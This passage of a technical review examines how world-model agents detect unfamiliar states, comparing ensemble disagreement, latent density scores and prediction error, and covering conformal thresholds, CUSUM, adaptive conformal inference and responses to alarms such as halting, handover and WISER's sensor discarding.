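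1. From the rollouts of each agent, they selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts.
2. The world model generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each start.
3. An added decoder read the body's position from each imagined latent state.
4. A simulator carried out the same actions from the same start. The distance between the simulated and the imagined body was the true error.

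From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, where it stayed low throughout. The true error grew in both cases. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the drift towards familiar latent regions described earlier. For example, if a walker is falling in a way that was absent from the training data, the model may soon imagine it walking normally again. The ensemble members then agree because they receive a familiar latent state. Their low disagreement is correct for that imagined state, even though the real walker is on the floor.

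By contrast, when an ensemble predicted body measurements instead of latent states for a similar simulated cheetah, its rollout from an unfamiliar start became erratic and its disagreement stayed high. Much of the confidence in ensembles comes from models of this type.

The RSSM rollouts also overestimated rewards, apparently because a trained agent does well in the familiar regions. A planner using them could therefore get a high predicted reward and a low uncertainty score for the same inaccurate rollout.

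Berger and colleagues report that disagreement fails over long rollouts, but they accept that it is informative about a single transition. They suspect that the failure comes from how an RSSM learns its latent space, but they did not test this or examine other kinds of latent model, and they leave a formal account of the mechanism to later work. They treat the drift plots as qualitative, and the decoder that reads out body positions is imperfect.

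Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement scores, and extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without any drift. This selection effect can't explain why error grew while disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, which is the more worrying result for a detector. The world never changed during these tests, so they don't measure how well an ensemble detects changes such as a broken door or a slippery road.

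UNISafe's value function gives some protection against the drift. It keeps the lowest margin along a rollout, so one transition with high disagreement marks the whole path as unsafe, even if disagreement falls afterwards. This does not help when the error grows without a peak in disagreement.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a similar gap in a driving experiment, where an agent in the CARLA simulator lost information about obstacles from its latent states during imagined rollouts. Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the agent avoided none of the obstacles, and ensemble disagreement detected them with an AUROC of only 0.52. The problem is that the planner's uncertainty term did not reflect the disappearance of the obstacles from its forecasts. The AUROC alone does not show a failure, because disagreement should be low for familiar obstacles.

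### The slippery car

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) directly compared disagreement with prediction error. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score, JRD, hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone, and Cao and Bansal call such an ensemble "confidently wrong".

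The latent prediction error, by contrast, rose sharply on entry. Cao and Bansal's own filter uses this error to set the size of a neighbourhood around the predicted state. Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the neighbourhood when recent errors have been large. The filter bases its decision on the least safe latent state in that neighbourhood. In the same test, it intervened early and steered the car past the obstacle.

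Cao and Bansal used the car to illustrate a mechanism and a robot arm for their quantitative comparison. In simulation, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, the error-based filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then created two mismatches, by changing the world model's assumed time step and by feeding it images two or four steps old. With these mismatches, the error-based filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. UNISafe often left the task unfinished because its score repeatedly crossed the threshold and the arm stalled.

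The task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin with a real robot arm. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recordings that had failed and 20 that had succeeded, using each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A rescue means the filter turned a failed recording into a success.

| Condition | Error-based filter | UNISafe | LatentSafe and ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | many rescues | many rescues | many rescues |
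| Sudden, forceful throw | many rescues | many rescues | few rescues |
| Images ten steps old | many rescues | at most half as many | at most half as many |

The ACoFi filter adjusts its threshold according to how consistent its own value estimates are. With old images, the best of the three competing filters made half as many rescues as the error-based filter. Cao and Bansal suspect that an old image still produces a familiar latent state, so the ensemble's members agree. The prediction error rises because the image no longer fits the arm's actions.

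The slippery car is arguably an unfair test of ensembles. Nothing in the input revealed the change of speed, so no score could have warned of it before the car entered the zone. Seo and colleagues had also assumed there would be no unknown disturbances, but an operator rarely knows in advance whether that assumption will hold.

The forceful throw is better evidence in the case for ensemble disagreement. UNISafe flagged the action itself as unfamiliar and could block it. When an action could send a tomato into the air or topple a Jenga tower, a warning beforehand is more useful than an accurate error afterwards, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive. Their filter's signal also rose when the tomato bounced chaotically but harmlessly as the arm picked up the dustpan. If an ensemble's members had learned to model the bouncing, their disagreement could have stayed low.

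The low failure rate in the vase simulation is less clear evidence for ensembles, because a filter can keep breakages low by stalling the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the general complexity of the task caused UNISafe's alarms. They compared disagreement and prediction error only as alternatives. A filter could use disagreement before an action and prediction error after it, but it would need a way to keep frequent disagreement alarms from stalling the robot.

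## Density-based detectors in latent space

A density score estimates familiarity directly, whereas ensemble disagreement measures it indirectly, through networks that tend to diverge where training data were scarce. The designer fits a probability density p̂ to the latent vectors of the training data and gives a new vector z the score −log p̂(z), which is high where training vectors were rare. Like disagreement, the score works on states that the world model has only predicted.

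### Four estimators

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training vectors as one Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, the score is

(z − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations along each direction of the cloud. Up to a constant, it is twice the negative log density of a Gaussian. The small term λI makes the matrix invertible. It is necessary for Dreamer's discrete codes because the 32 probabilities of each variable always sum to 1, so Σ alone has no inverse.

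Kernel density estimation places a small bump K of width h on each of the n training vectors and averages the bumps:

p̂(z) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) · Σ_i K((z − z_i) / h)

Here d is the number of dimensions. The estimate can fit a cloud of any shape, but it needs a well-chosen h and gets worse as d grows.

Suppose one feature is −1 when a door is shut and +1 when it is open, and both are equally common in training. A half-open door, which never occurred in training, has the value 0. This is the mean, so its Mahalanobis score is 0, while both normal states score 1. A kernel density estimate with Gaussian kernels of width 0.2 gives the half-open door a score of 11.8 and the normal states a score of about 0.

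A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses z into a smaller code u and rebuilds z from it. As with an RSSM, training maximises the ELBO, but here there is no history, so the prior p(u) is the same for every input:

log p(z) ≥ E[log p(z | u)] − KL[q(u | z) ‖ p(u)]

The negative of this bound can serve as a density score. Many detectors keep only the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖², where ẑ is the reconstructed vector. This is simpler, but without the KL term the score no longer bounds the density.

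A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns training vectors into Gaussian noise. It gives the density exactly:

log p(z) = log p_noise(f(z)) + log |det ∂f/∂z|

The last part, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around z. If f spreads a small region over a large part of the noise distribution, the small region must have held a lot of the training data.

### Common states and expected states

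By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence of observations, given the actions, is a product of conditional terms:

p(x_1, …, x_T | actions) = ∏_t p(x_t | past)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of surprisals. Prediction error measured as negative log-likelihood is therefore also a density score, for the transition given the past. The squared error of a JEPA is equivalent to such a score, up to a constant and a scale, because it corresponds to a Gaussian with fixed variance.

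When the four estimators are applied to one latent vector at a time, they give a marginal density, p(z_t), which is not conditioned on the past. This density measures how common a state is, whereas surprise measures how unexpected it is given what came before. The table uses invented probabilities for the jammed door and for a wall picture that appeared in one training frame in 10,000. In the picture example, the agent is standing still with the picture already in view.

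| Event | Marginal probability | Marginal score (nats) | Probability given the past | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens after the right key | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Door stays shut after the right key | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Rare picture is still there | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Shut doors are common, so the jammed door gets a lower marginal score than the working one, but its surprisal is high. The picture gets a high marginal score because the scene is rare, but its surprisal is low because a model that has learned that pictures stay where they are predicts the next frame almost perfectly.

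One fault in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed state is a normal state, so marginal detectors, which score each state on its own, cannot detect the fault. Detecting it requires a comparison with earlier states or actions. When the benchmark instead shifts the whole distribution of observations, kernel density estimation detects the change almost perfectly.

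The choice of vector can blur this distinction. A density over triples of state, action and next state would flag the jammed door, because "shut, use key, shut" was rare in training. A density over an RSSM's whole latent state might also flag it, since h_t records that the agent has used the key. The drawback is that the density must be estimated in a larger space.

### The likelihood paradox

A learned density can fail badly even as a measure of what is common. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each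 image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihood would have passed the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 test images.

The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), and with two other types of model, including a VAE. It did not happen in reverse, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

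In the flow, the house numbers had a slightly lower noise density than the training images, as a detector would need, but their much higher volume term outweighed this difference. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the paradox remained. They attribute it partly to the variance of the data. Suppose a model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. These images are closer to the peak, so their average log density is higher by 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats in total.

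*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) states the general rule by splitting the average log-likelihood of a data set q under a model p into two parts:

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL[q ‖ p] − H(q)

The KL term lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar data, while the entropy term H(q) raises the likelihood of simple data. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch lowers the log-likelihood by 0.32 nats per dimension, but the lower entropy raises it by 0.69.

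*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows trained on pixels learn local pixel correlations and generic transformations that aren't specific to the training images. This is a reason to estimate the density of latent vectors instead. But unfamiliar images can also get a higher density than training images in latent space. If an encoder responds only weakly to unfamiliar images, their vectors may lie near the centre of the training vectors, where a Gaussian density is highest.

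### Typical sets and a reply

A point can have a high density and still almost never occur. In a Gaussian with d dimensions and standard deviation σ, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d from it. For 3,072 dimensions that is 55 standard deviations. The region near the mean is so small that it holds almost no probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers occupy such a region in the CIFAR-10 model, which never generates anything resembling them. Their test therefore flags a batch of M images if its average surprisal is too high or too low:

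|(1/M) · Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

H is the average surprisal on the training data, and ε comes from resampling held-out data. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It failed when the likelihoods of the training data and the new data coincided. With one model trained on clothing images, it could not flag pictures of letters even in batches of 25. The test also assumes that images are independent, but ten consecutive frames from an agent's camera are nearly identical.

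Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the mismatch between typical and high-density regions, and argue that a failed likelihood test need not mean that the model is wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that the model probably is wrong. If images of house numbers had a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, sampling from it could produce them, but nobody expects to find one even in an infinite sample. If the two distributions overlapped, no test could separate them perfectly, and a badly estimated model could even detect outliers better than an exact one. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the true density of house numbers is zero and that the model overestimates it.

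Training hardly penalises such an error, because a model that assigns 1% of its total probability to house numbers loses only 0.01 nats per training image. If the house numbers fill a region narrower than that of the training images by a factor of just over two in each of the 3,072 dimensions, that 1% produces a gap of 3,300 bits.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the model's typical set, while Zhang and colleagues' objection concerns the real data's typical set. A model can overestimate a region's density and still almost never generate samples there. Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests can help, but suggest that they may do so by correcting for estimation error.

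They also prove that no detector of single inputs can beat chance against all possible shifts, even with exact knowledge of the training distribution. For example, a density score can't detect the broken television described earlier, because the black screen is as probable as any other random picture.

Methods that correct the likelihood show this trade-off in practice. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports AUROC for a VAE trained on pictures of clothing. The likelihood-ratio method compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model of image backgrounds, and the input-complexity method adjusts the likelihood for how well an image compresses.

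| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Scenes (LSUN) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.165 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.864 | 0.546 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Input complexity | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.508 | 0.490 |
| Frequency regularisation | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the repairs work on the digits but fail on another data set that plain likelihood handled almost perfectly. The paper's own method avoids this problem, and another repair scored at least 0.96 on all eight test sets. The theorem guarantees only that each test fails on some shift, which may not be in the benchmark.

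### Reading a density from a JEPA

*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the loss of a standard JEPA has no marginal density term such as −log p(z). Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that the encoder still learns the density through the loss term that prevents collapse.

The argument uses the flow formula. If training forces the features into a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all of them lie on a thin shell and have about the same density. The noise term is then almost constant, and only the volume term can reflect differences in the data. The score is

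JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ_k log σ_k(J(x))

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each feature changes with each pixel, and σ_k are its singular values, the factors by which the encoder stretches different directions. A high score means a common image. In one dimension, suppose 90% of training images have a brightness in the lower half of the range and the encoder spreads its outputs evenly from 0 to 1. It must stretch the lower half by 1.8 and shrink the upper half to 0.2 of its width. The scores differ by ln 9, which is exactly the difference in log density.

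On artificial data with a known density, JEPA-SCORE's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. For large image encoders such as DINOv2, the evidence is mostly qualitative. Images from data sets absent from pretraining, such as pictures of galaxies, scored much lower than ordinary photographs. Balestriero and colleagues call this a first step and don't report detection rates. The test JEPA-SCORE most needs is the one Glow failed, because the score consists of the same kind of volume term that led Glow to assign high likelihood to images of house numbers.

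The theorem also assumes that training has fully succeeded. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) found that the features of one such model, LeJEPA, do not follow the intended Gaussian distribution. The loss term that pulls different views of an image together makes the length of a feature vector depend on its direction, which conflicts with the Gaussian target. The noise term therefore varies, and leaving it out biases the score. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) describes the same Gaussian regulariser in LeWorldModel, so the problem may also affect world models, although LeWorldModel predicts the next state instead of matching views.

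The amount of computation is another obstacle. For 384 features and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the Jacobian has 58 million entries. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) calls the exact calculation impractical inside iterative procedures, and an alarm that runs at every step would face the same problem. Offline uses are easier, and *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene-expression data.

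### Keeping DINO-WM's planner near its data

DINO-WM is a world model that predicts the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Its planner samples many action sequences, uses the model to predict their results, keeps those that end closest to a goal image and samples again around them. Such a search can settle on a sequence that appears to reach the goal only because the model's prediction is wrong.

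Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a density score to the planner's cost. They train a VAE on the latent states of the world model's own training images and charge each imagined state for its reconstruction error:

cost = goal error + w · Σ_i (reconstruction error of z_i)

They tested this in simulation with a robot arm that moves small particles, a rope or a cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small, with as few as 100 five-frame sequences for the cloth. The table shows the Chamfer distance between the final and intended arrangements (lower is better), which is based on the distance from each particle to its nearest counterpart.

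| Task | w = 0 (DINO-WM) | w = 0.25 | Best w for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.146 | 1.014 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 5.372 |

A single weight of 0.25 improves all three tasks, but each figure is an average over only five scenes. The cloth result goes from 5.4 to 8.2 and then to 6.1 as the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so noise may account for much of the difference. The experiment measures planning and gives no false-alarm or detection rate.

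Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty biases the planner against unseen states, including harmless ones. The penalty can also miss impossible transitions, because the VAE scores each state separately. If the model predicts that a rope will jump from one familiar shape to another, the impossible jump adds no penalty because both shapes have a low reconstruction error.

### MEND

A density conditioned on the current state can register such a jump. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, use one to look for "latent hallucinations", predicted states that the real environment could not reach. They start from Bayes' rule:

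p(ẑ_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) ∝ p(ẑ_{t+1} | z_t) · p(a_t | z_t, ẑ_{t+1})

The first factor is high if the predicted state is reachable from the current one under some action. The second is high if the chosen action explains the change. MEND uses only the first factor, and it estimates the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(ẑ_{t+1} | z_t), called the score, instead of the density itself.

1. Take a real pair of consecutive latent states and add Gaussian noise ε, scaled by σ, to the second.
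2. Train a network to output −ε/σ from the noisy state and the current state. The best possible output is the slope of the log density of real next states, smoothed by the noise.
3. At run time, give the network the world model's prediction. The squared length of its output is the alarm signal.
4. The latent state is a grid of 196 vectors, one for each patch of the image. The length of the output at each patch indicates where the prediction is wrong.

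If only one next state is possible and the prediction misses it by a distance r, the slope has length r/σ² and points back towards the valid state. The signal grows with the square of this length, so doubling the miss quadruples it. However, the signal is zero exactly halfway between two equally likely next states, because the slopes towards them cancel, even though the density there may be very low.

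Alrasheed and colleagues tested the signal on DINO-WM's predictions in two simulated navigation tasks:

| Task | MEND: AUROC | Gaussian: AUROC | MEND: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 |

Localisation is the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying the wrong patches, where random guessing scores 0.50. It stayed nearly constant deep into imagined rollouts, while the total error more than doubled.

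The experiment labelled the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so AUROC measures how well MEND separates large errors from small ones. A prediction with a large error may still be a possible state. Alrasheed and colleagues report that the result is stable when they move this dividing line. They describe the Gaussian baseline as weak and attribute MEND's advantage to its ability to represent several separate futures. But they fitted the baseline to valid states, apparently without conditioning on the current state, so some of the advantage may come from conditioning alone.

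Leaving out the action did not hurt performance in these tests. A version that received it scored 0.799 on Wall, and a detector based only on the second factor scored 0.490. The world model already uses the action to make its prediction, so even its wrong predictions tend to fit the action. The omission would matter if the world changed. A shut door commonly stays shut when the agent isn't opening it, so MEND's network would classify the jammed door as normal even if it received the real next state.

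MEND can also move a prediction along the slope to correct it. One such step improved almost every prediction, but reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that part of the error lies along the set of reachable states. If the model predicts that the agent will turn left when it will turn right, the predicted state is still a valid future, so its density can't show that the prediction is wrong.

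## From a score to an alarm and a response

A surprise score is one number per step. To use it, an operator needs a rule for when the score triggers an alarm and a plan for what the agent does then. The KL bound computes its own limit, but the other scores need a threshold.

### False alarms over a whole episode

In the earlier example of a 100-step episode, small error rates per step added up. Many episodes are longer, and those in the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues last up to 500 steps. If the steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of normal 500-step episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). At 0.1% per step, the share would still be 39%. Keeping it to 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

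Scores at successive steps are correlated in practice. An awkward landing that raises the score at one step usually raises it at the next, so false alarms tend to come in runs. At a rate of 1% per step, there are five false alarms per 500-step episode on average, whatever the correlation. If they come in runs of ten that start at random, about 39% of episodes contain at least one run. In the extreme case, all the scores in an episode are high or low together, and only 1% of episodes have any false alarms. An operator who wants to know how often a robot will stop for no reason therefore has to count alarms over whole normal episodes, because the rate per step isn't enough to work it out.

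### The largest normal score

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score on held-out normal episodes. Haider and colleagues used this rule for PEDM. Mittag and colleagues kept it for PEDM in their benchmark, where most other detectors use a high percentile of the normal scores.

Haider and colleagues held out five episodes. If a sixth normal episode comes from the same conditions, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest score. Under this rule, the new episode therefore has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. Correlation between steps doesn't affect this result, because the argument compares whole episodes. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% takes 99 held-out episodes. However, adding episodes can only raise the threshold, and one unusually high score may raise it so far that the detector misses real changes.

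### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this counting argument into a general method. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the "split" version, which keeps the data for setting the threshold separate from the training data. For a detector, it works as follows:

1. Collect n scores from normal data that the model did not train on.
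2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score is higher.

With 99 calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold. With a rate of 1%, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration scores.

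The guarantee holds for any world model and any distribution of scores. But it requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally probable. Consecutive steps of an episode usually violate this because neighbouring scores resemble each other. Whole episodes from the same conditions are closer to exchangeable, so a designer can reduce each episode to one number, such as its highest score, and calibrate on those numbers. Cao and Bansal also calibrate by trajectory, but they use a high percentile of each trajectory's errors instead of the highest.

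The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With one particular set of 99 scores, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, quote an upper bound of 1/(2√(t + 1)) + 1/t on the average gap when the data are independent and the threshold uses t − 1 past scores. The bound is 6 percentage points at t = 100 and 0.5 at t = 10,000.

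The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, not the chance of detecting a shift. A detector that drew its scores from a random number generator would satisfy it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but would flag only 5% of shifted steps.

A shift at deployment breaks exchangeability. This is no problem when the operator wants to detect the shift, because the alarm is supposed to be evidence that the new data differ from the calibration data. But harmless changes also break exchangeability. If a warehouse replaces its lamps, the false-alarm rate under the new lighting may be far above 5%. The response to an alarm can break it too. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their safety filter may steer the robot through recovery movements that are absent from the calibration data.

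### CUSUM

A threshold on single scores can't distinguish a lasting novelty from a one-off anomaly. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954, gathers evidence over several steps. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give, it keeps a running total:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the surprise score or another error at step t, v is its normal average, and k is a slack that absorbs small excesses. The total g_t rises when e_t is above v + k, falls when e_t is below it, and never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when g_t exceeds a threshold.

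In the following invented run, v = 1, k = 0.5 and the threshold is 3. A one-off disturbance occurs at step 3, and a lasting change begins at step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score e_t | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Total g_t | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The alarm comes at step 9, the fourth step of the change. The disturbance has the highest score in the run, so any threshold on single scores that flagged the change would also have flagged the disturbance. However, CUSUM detects changes with a delay and may miss a brief anomaly altogether.

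The formula has no built-in false-alarm rate, so the designer still has to set the threshold from normal episodes, for example by applying conformal prediction to each episode's highest total. CUSUM also depends on an accurate v. If normal scores at deployment average only 0.01 above v + k, the total rises by about 3 in 300 steps, enough to set off the alarm in the example.

CUSUM has performed poorly so far. It had a mean AUROC of 0.495 in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the lowest of eight detectors. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, its AUROC was 0.41 when the dynamics of Acrobot changed, so normal steps tended to have higher totals than anomalous ones. A likely cause is that scores drift within normal episodes. The result also depends on which error CUSUM adds up, and Mittag and colleagues did not test it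 on the KL surprise of an RSSM.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès wanted prediction sets that stay reliable when the data change. A prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), moves the threshold after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The target error rate α stays fixed. The working rate at step t is α_t, and the threshold is the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. The error err_t is 1 if the real outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method adapts. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, an error lowers α_t by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each step without an error raises α_t by 0.00025, so 19 such steps reverse the effect of one error on α_t.

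The guarantee covers the average error rate over T steps:

|(1/T) · Σ_t err_t − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT)

The proof makes no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so no error can occur and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, every outcome counts as an error and α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the updates add up to α_{T+1} − α_1, this bound limits how far the number of errors can be from its target.

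For the values above, starting from α_1 = 5%, the right-hand side is 191/T. Over a 500-step episode, the bound allows an error rate of up to 43%, and it guarantees a rate within one percentage point of the target only after 19,100 steps. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. The 2021 analysis could give them only under strong assumptions, including that the size of the shift was known.

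ACI works badly as an alarm if every error sets it off, because the method keeps the error rate near its target whether or not the world has changed. If a shift pushes every score above the threshold in the example, α_t drops below 0 after 11 steps, and the alarm can't go off at the next step however large the score is. Gibbs and Candès saw the same behaviour over a longer period when they predicted the volatility of stock prices with a target error rate of 10%. With a fixed α_t, the prediction sets failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets kept their error rate close to 10%. That suits an investor who needs reliable prediction sets, but an alarm based on the adaptive sets would have sounded about as often in the crisis as in calm years.

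The threshold itself is more informative because it rises when errors become large. Cao and Bansal use it to set how cautious their safety filter is. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which introduced ACoFi, also uses ACI to adapt a filter while it runs.

Gui and colleagues found that a strict long-run guarantee makes a detector's threshold less accurate even when nothing changes. A perfectly calibrated detector with a 5% error rate makes about 500 errors in 10,000 independent steps, give or take about 22 by chance. A method that must keep the count closer to 500 has to deliberately set its threshold too high or too low to offset chance. They prove that a method can avoid this if the gap it permits between the actual and target error rates shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. ACI with a fixed step size guarantees a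 gap that shrinks as 1/T, so its threshold keeps fluctuating even when the data are stable. Step sizes that decrease over time reduce the fluctuation but weaken the long-run guarantee.

### The claim of a guaranteed detection rate

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims a guarantee on detection itself. Its detector uses conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs), which receive an extra input as context.

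1. The trained policy runs in the training environment, and five CVAEs learn to rebuild each next state, with the current state as context.
2. The policy runs for M further steps in the same environment. The detector records the reconstruction error of every CVAE at every step and sorts the 5M errors from smallest to largest.
3. The error a fraction δ of the way up this list becomes the threshold.
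4. At run time, the detector flags a transition if all five errors are at or above the threshold.

The calibration errors all come from normal transitions, so they can guarantee only how often the detector flags normal transitions, not the true positive rate of 1 − δ that the paper states. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is near the bottom of the range of normal errors, and a single CVAE would flag about 95% of normal transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of abnormal ones if their errors tend to be no smaller than normal errors, but calibration can't verify this assumption about the shift.

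The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. To reduce false positives, it uses five CVAEs and flags a transition only when all five errors exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, this would happen in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of normal transitions. However, requiring all five also makes abnormal transitions harder to flag, so the 95% detection rate is no longer guaranteed.

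No calibration method can avoid this trade-off without assumptions about the shift. A shift can be so slight that a detector flags its transitions about as often as normal ones. No method can therefore guarantee a detection rate above the false-alarm rate for every possible shift. The paper's experiments give overall AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in four simulated tasks, higher than those of four other detectors. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee.

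### Halting, handing over and adapting

In those experiments, an alarm ended the episode. Stopping works for a robot arm at a table, but a car in a fast lane or a walking robot in mid-stride may come to more harm by stopping than by continuing. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on how the agent responds to an alarm.

Handing over means that another controller or a person takes charge. UNISafe and the filter from Cao and Bansal, for example, both switch to a fallback policy. The fallback has to work in conditions strange enough to cause the alarm, even though it may have learned from the same world model. Handing control back can also fail, and Cao and Bansal attribute some of their unfinished episodes to the original policy, which had never learned to resume a task after an intervention.

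A milder response is to discard the current plan. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) does this for robots that carry out a series of actions before running the policy again. During the series, a learned model predicts how the latent features should change, and a monitor computes one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes. The score is 0 if the changes point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If the score is high, the robot drops the remaining actions. The cosine ignores the size of a change, so an arm that moves in the right direction but only half as far as predicted scores 0.

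Adapting means the agent learns from the new conditions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* uses a threshold on prediction error to trigger this learning. Adapting makes sense only if the change is lasting. If the cause is a dirty camera lens, further training teaches the world model to predict smudged images, and the detector can no longer pick up the fault.

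### WISER: discarding the surprising observation

If a sensor is faulty, the agent can ignore it and carry on. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, develops this response in a system called WISER. It has one method for agents with several sensors and another for agents with only one.

With several sensors, Zollicoffer and colleagues look for the set of readings that gives the lowest KL surprise:

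1. The encoder receives one sensor's reading at a time, with all the others blanked out, and the program computes the KL surprise of each resulting posterior.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors again, it blanks out the most surprising one and recomputes the KL surprise, then also blanks out the next, and so on to a chosen depth.
4. From all these candidates, it keeps the latent state with the lowest KL surprise, and the policy acts on that.

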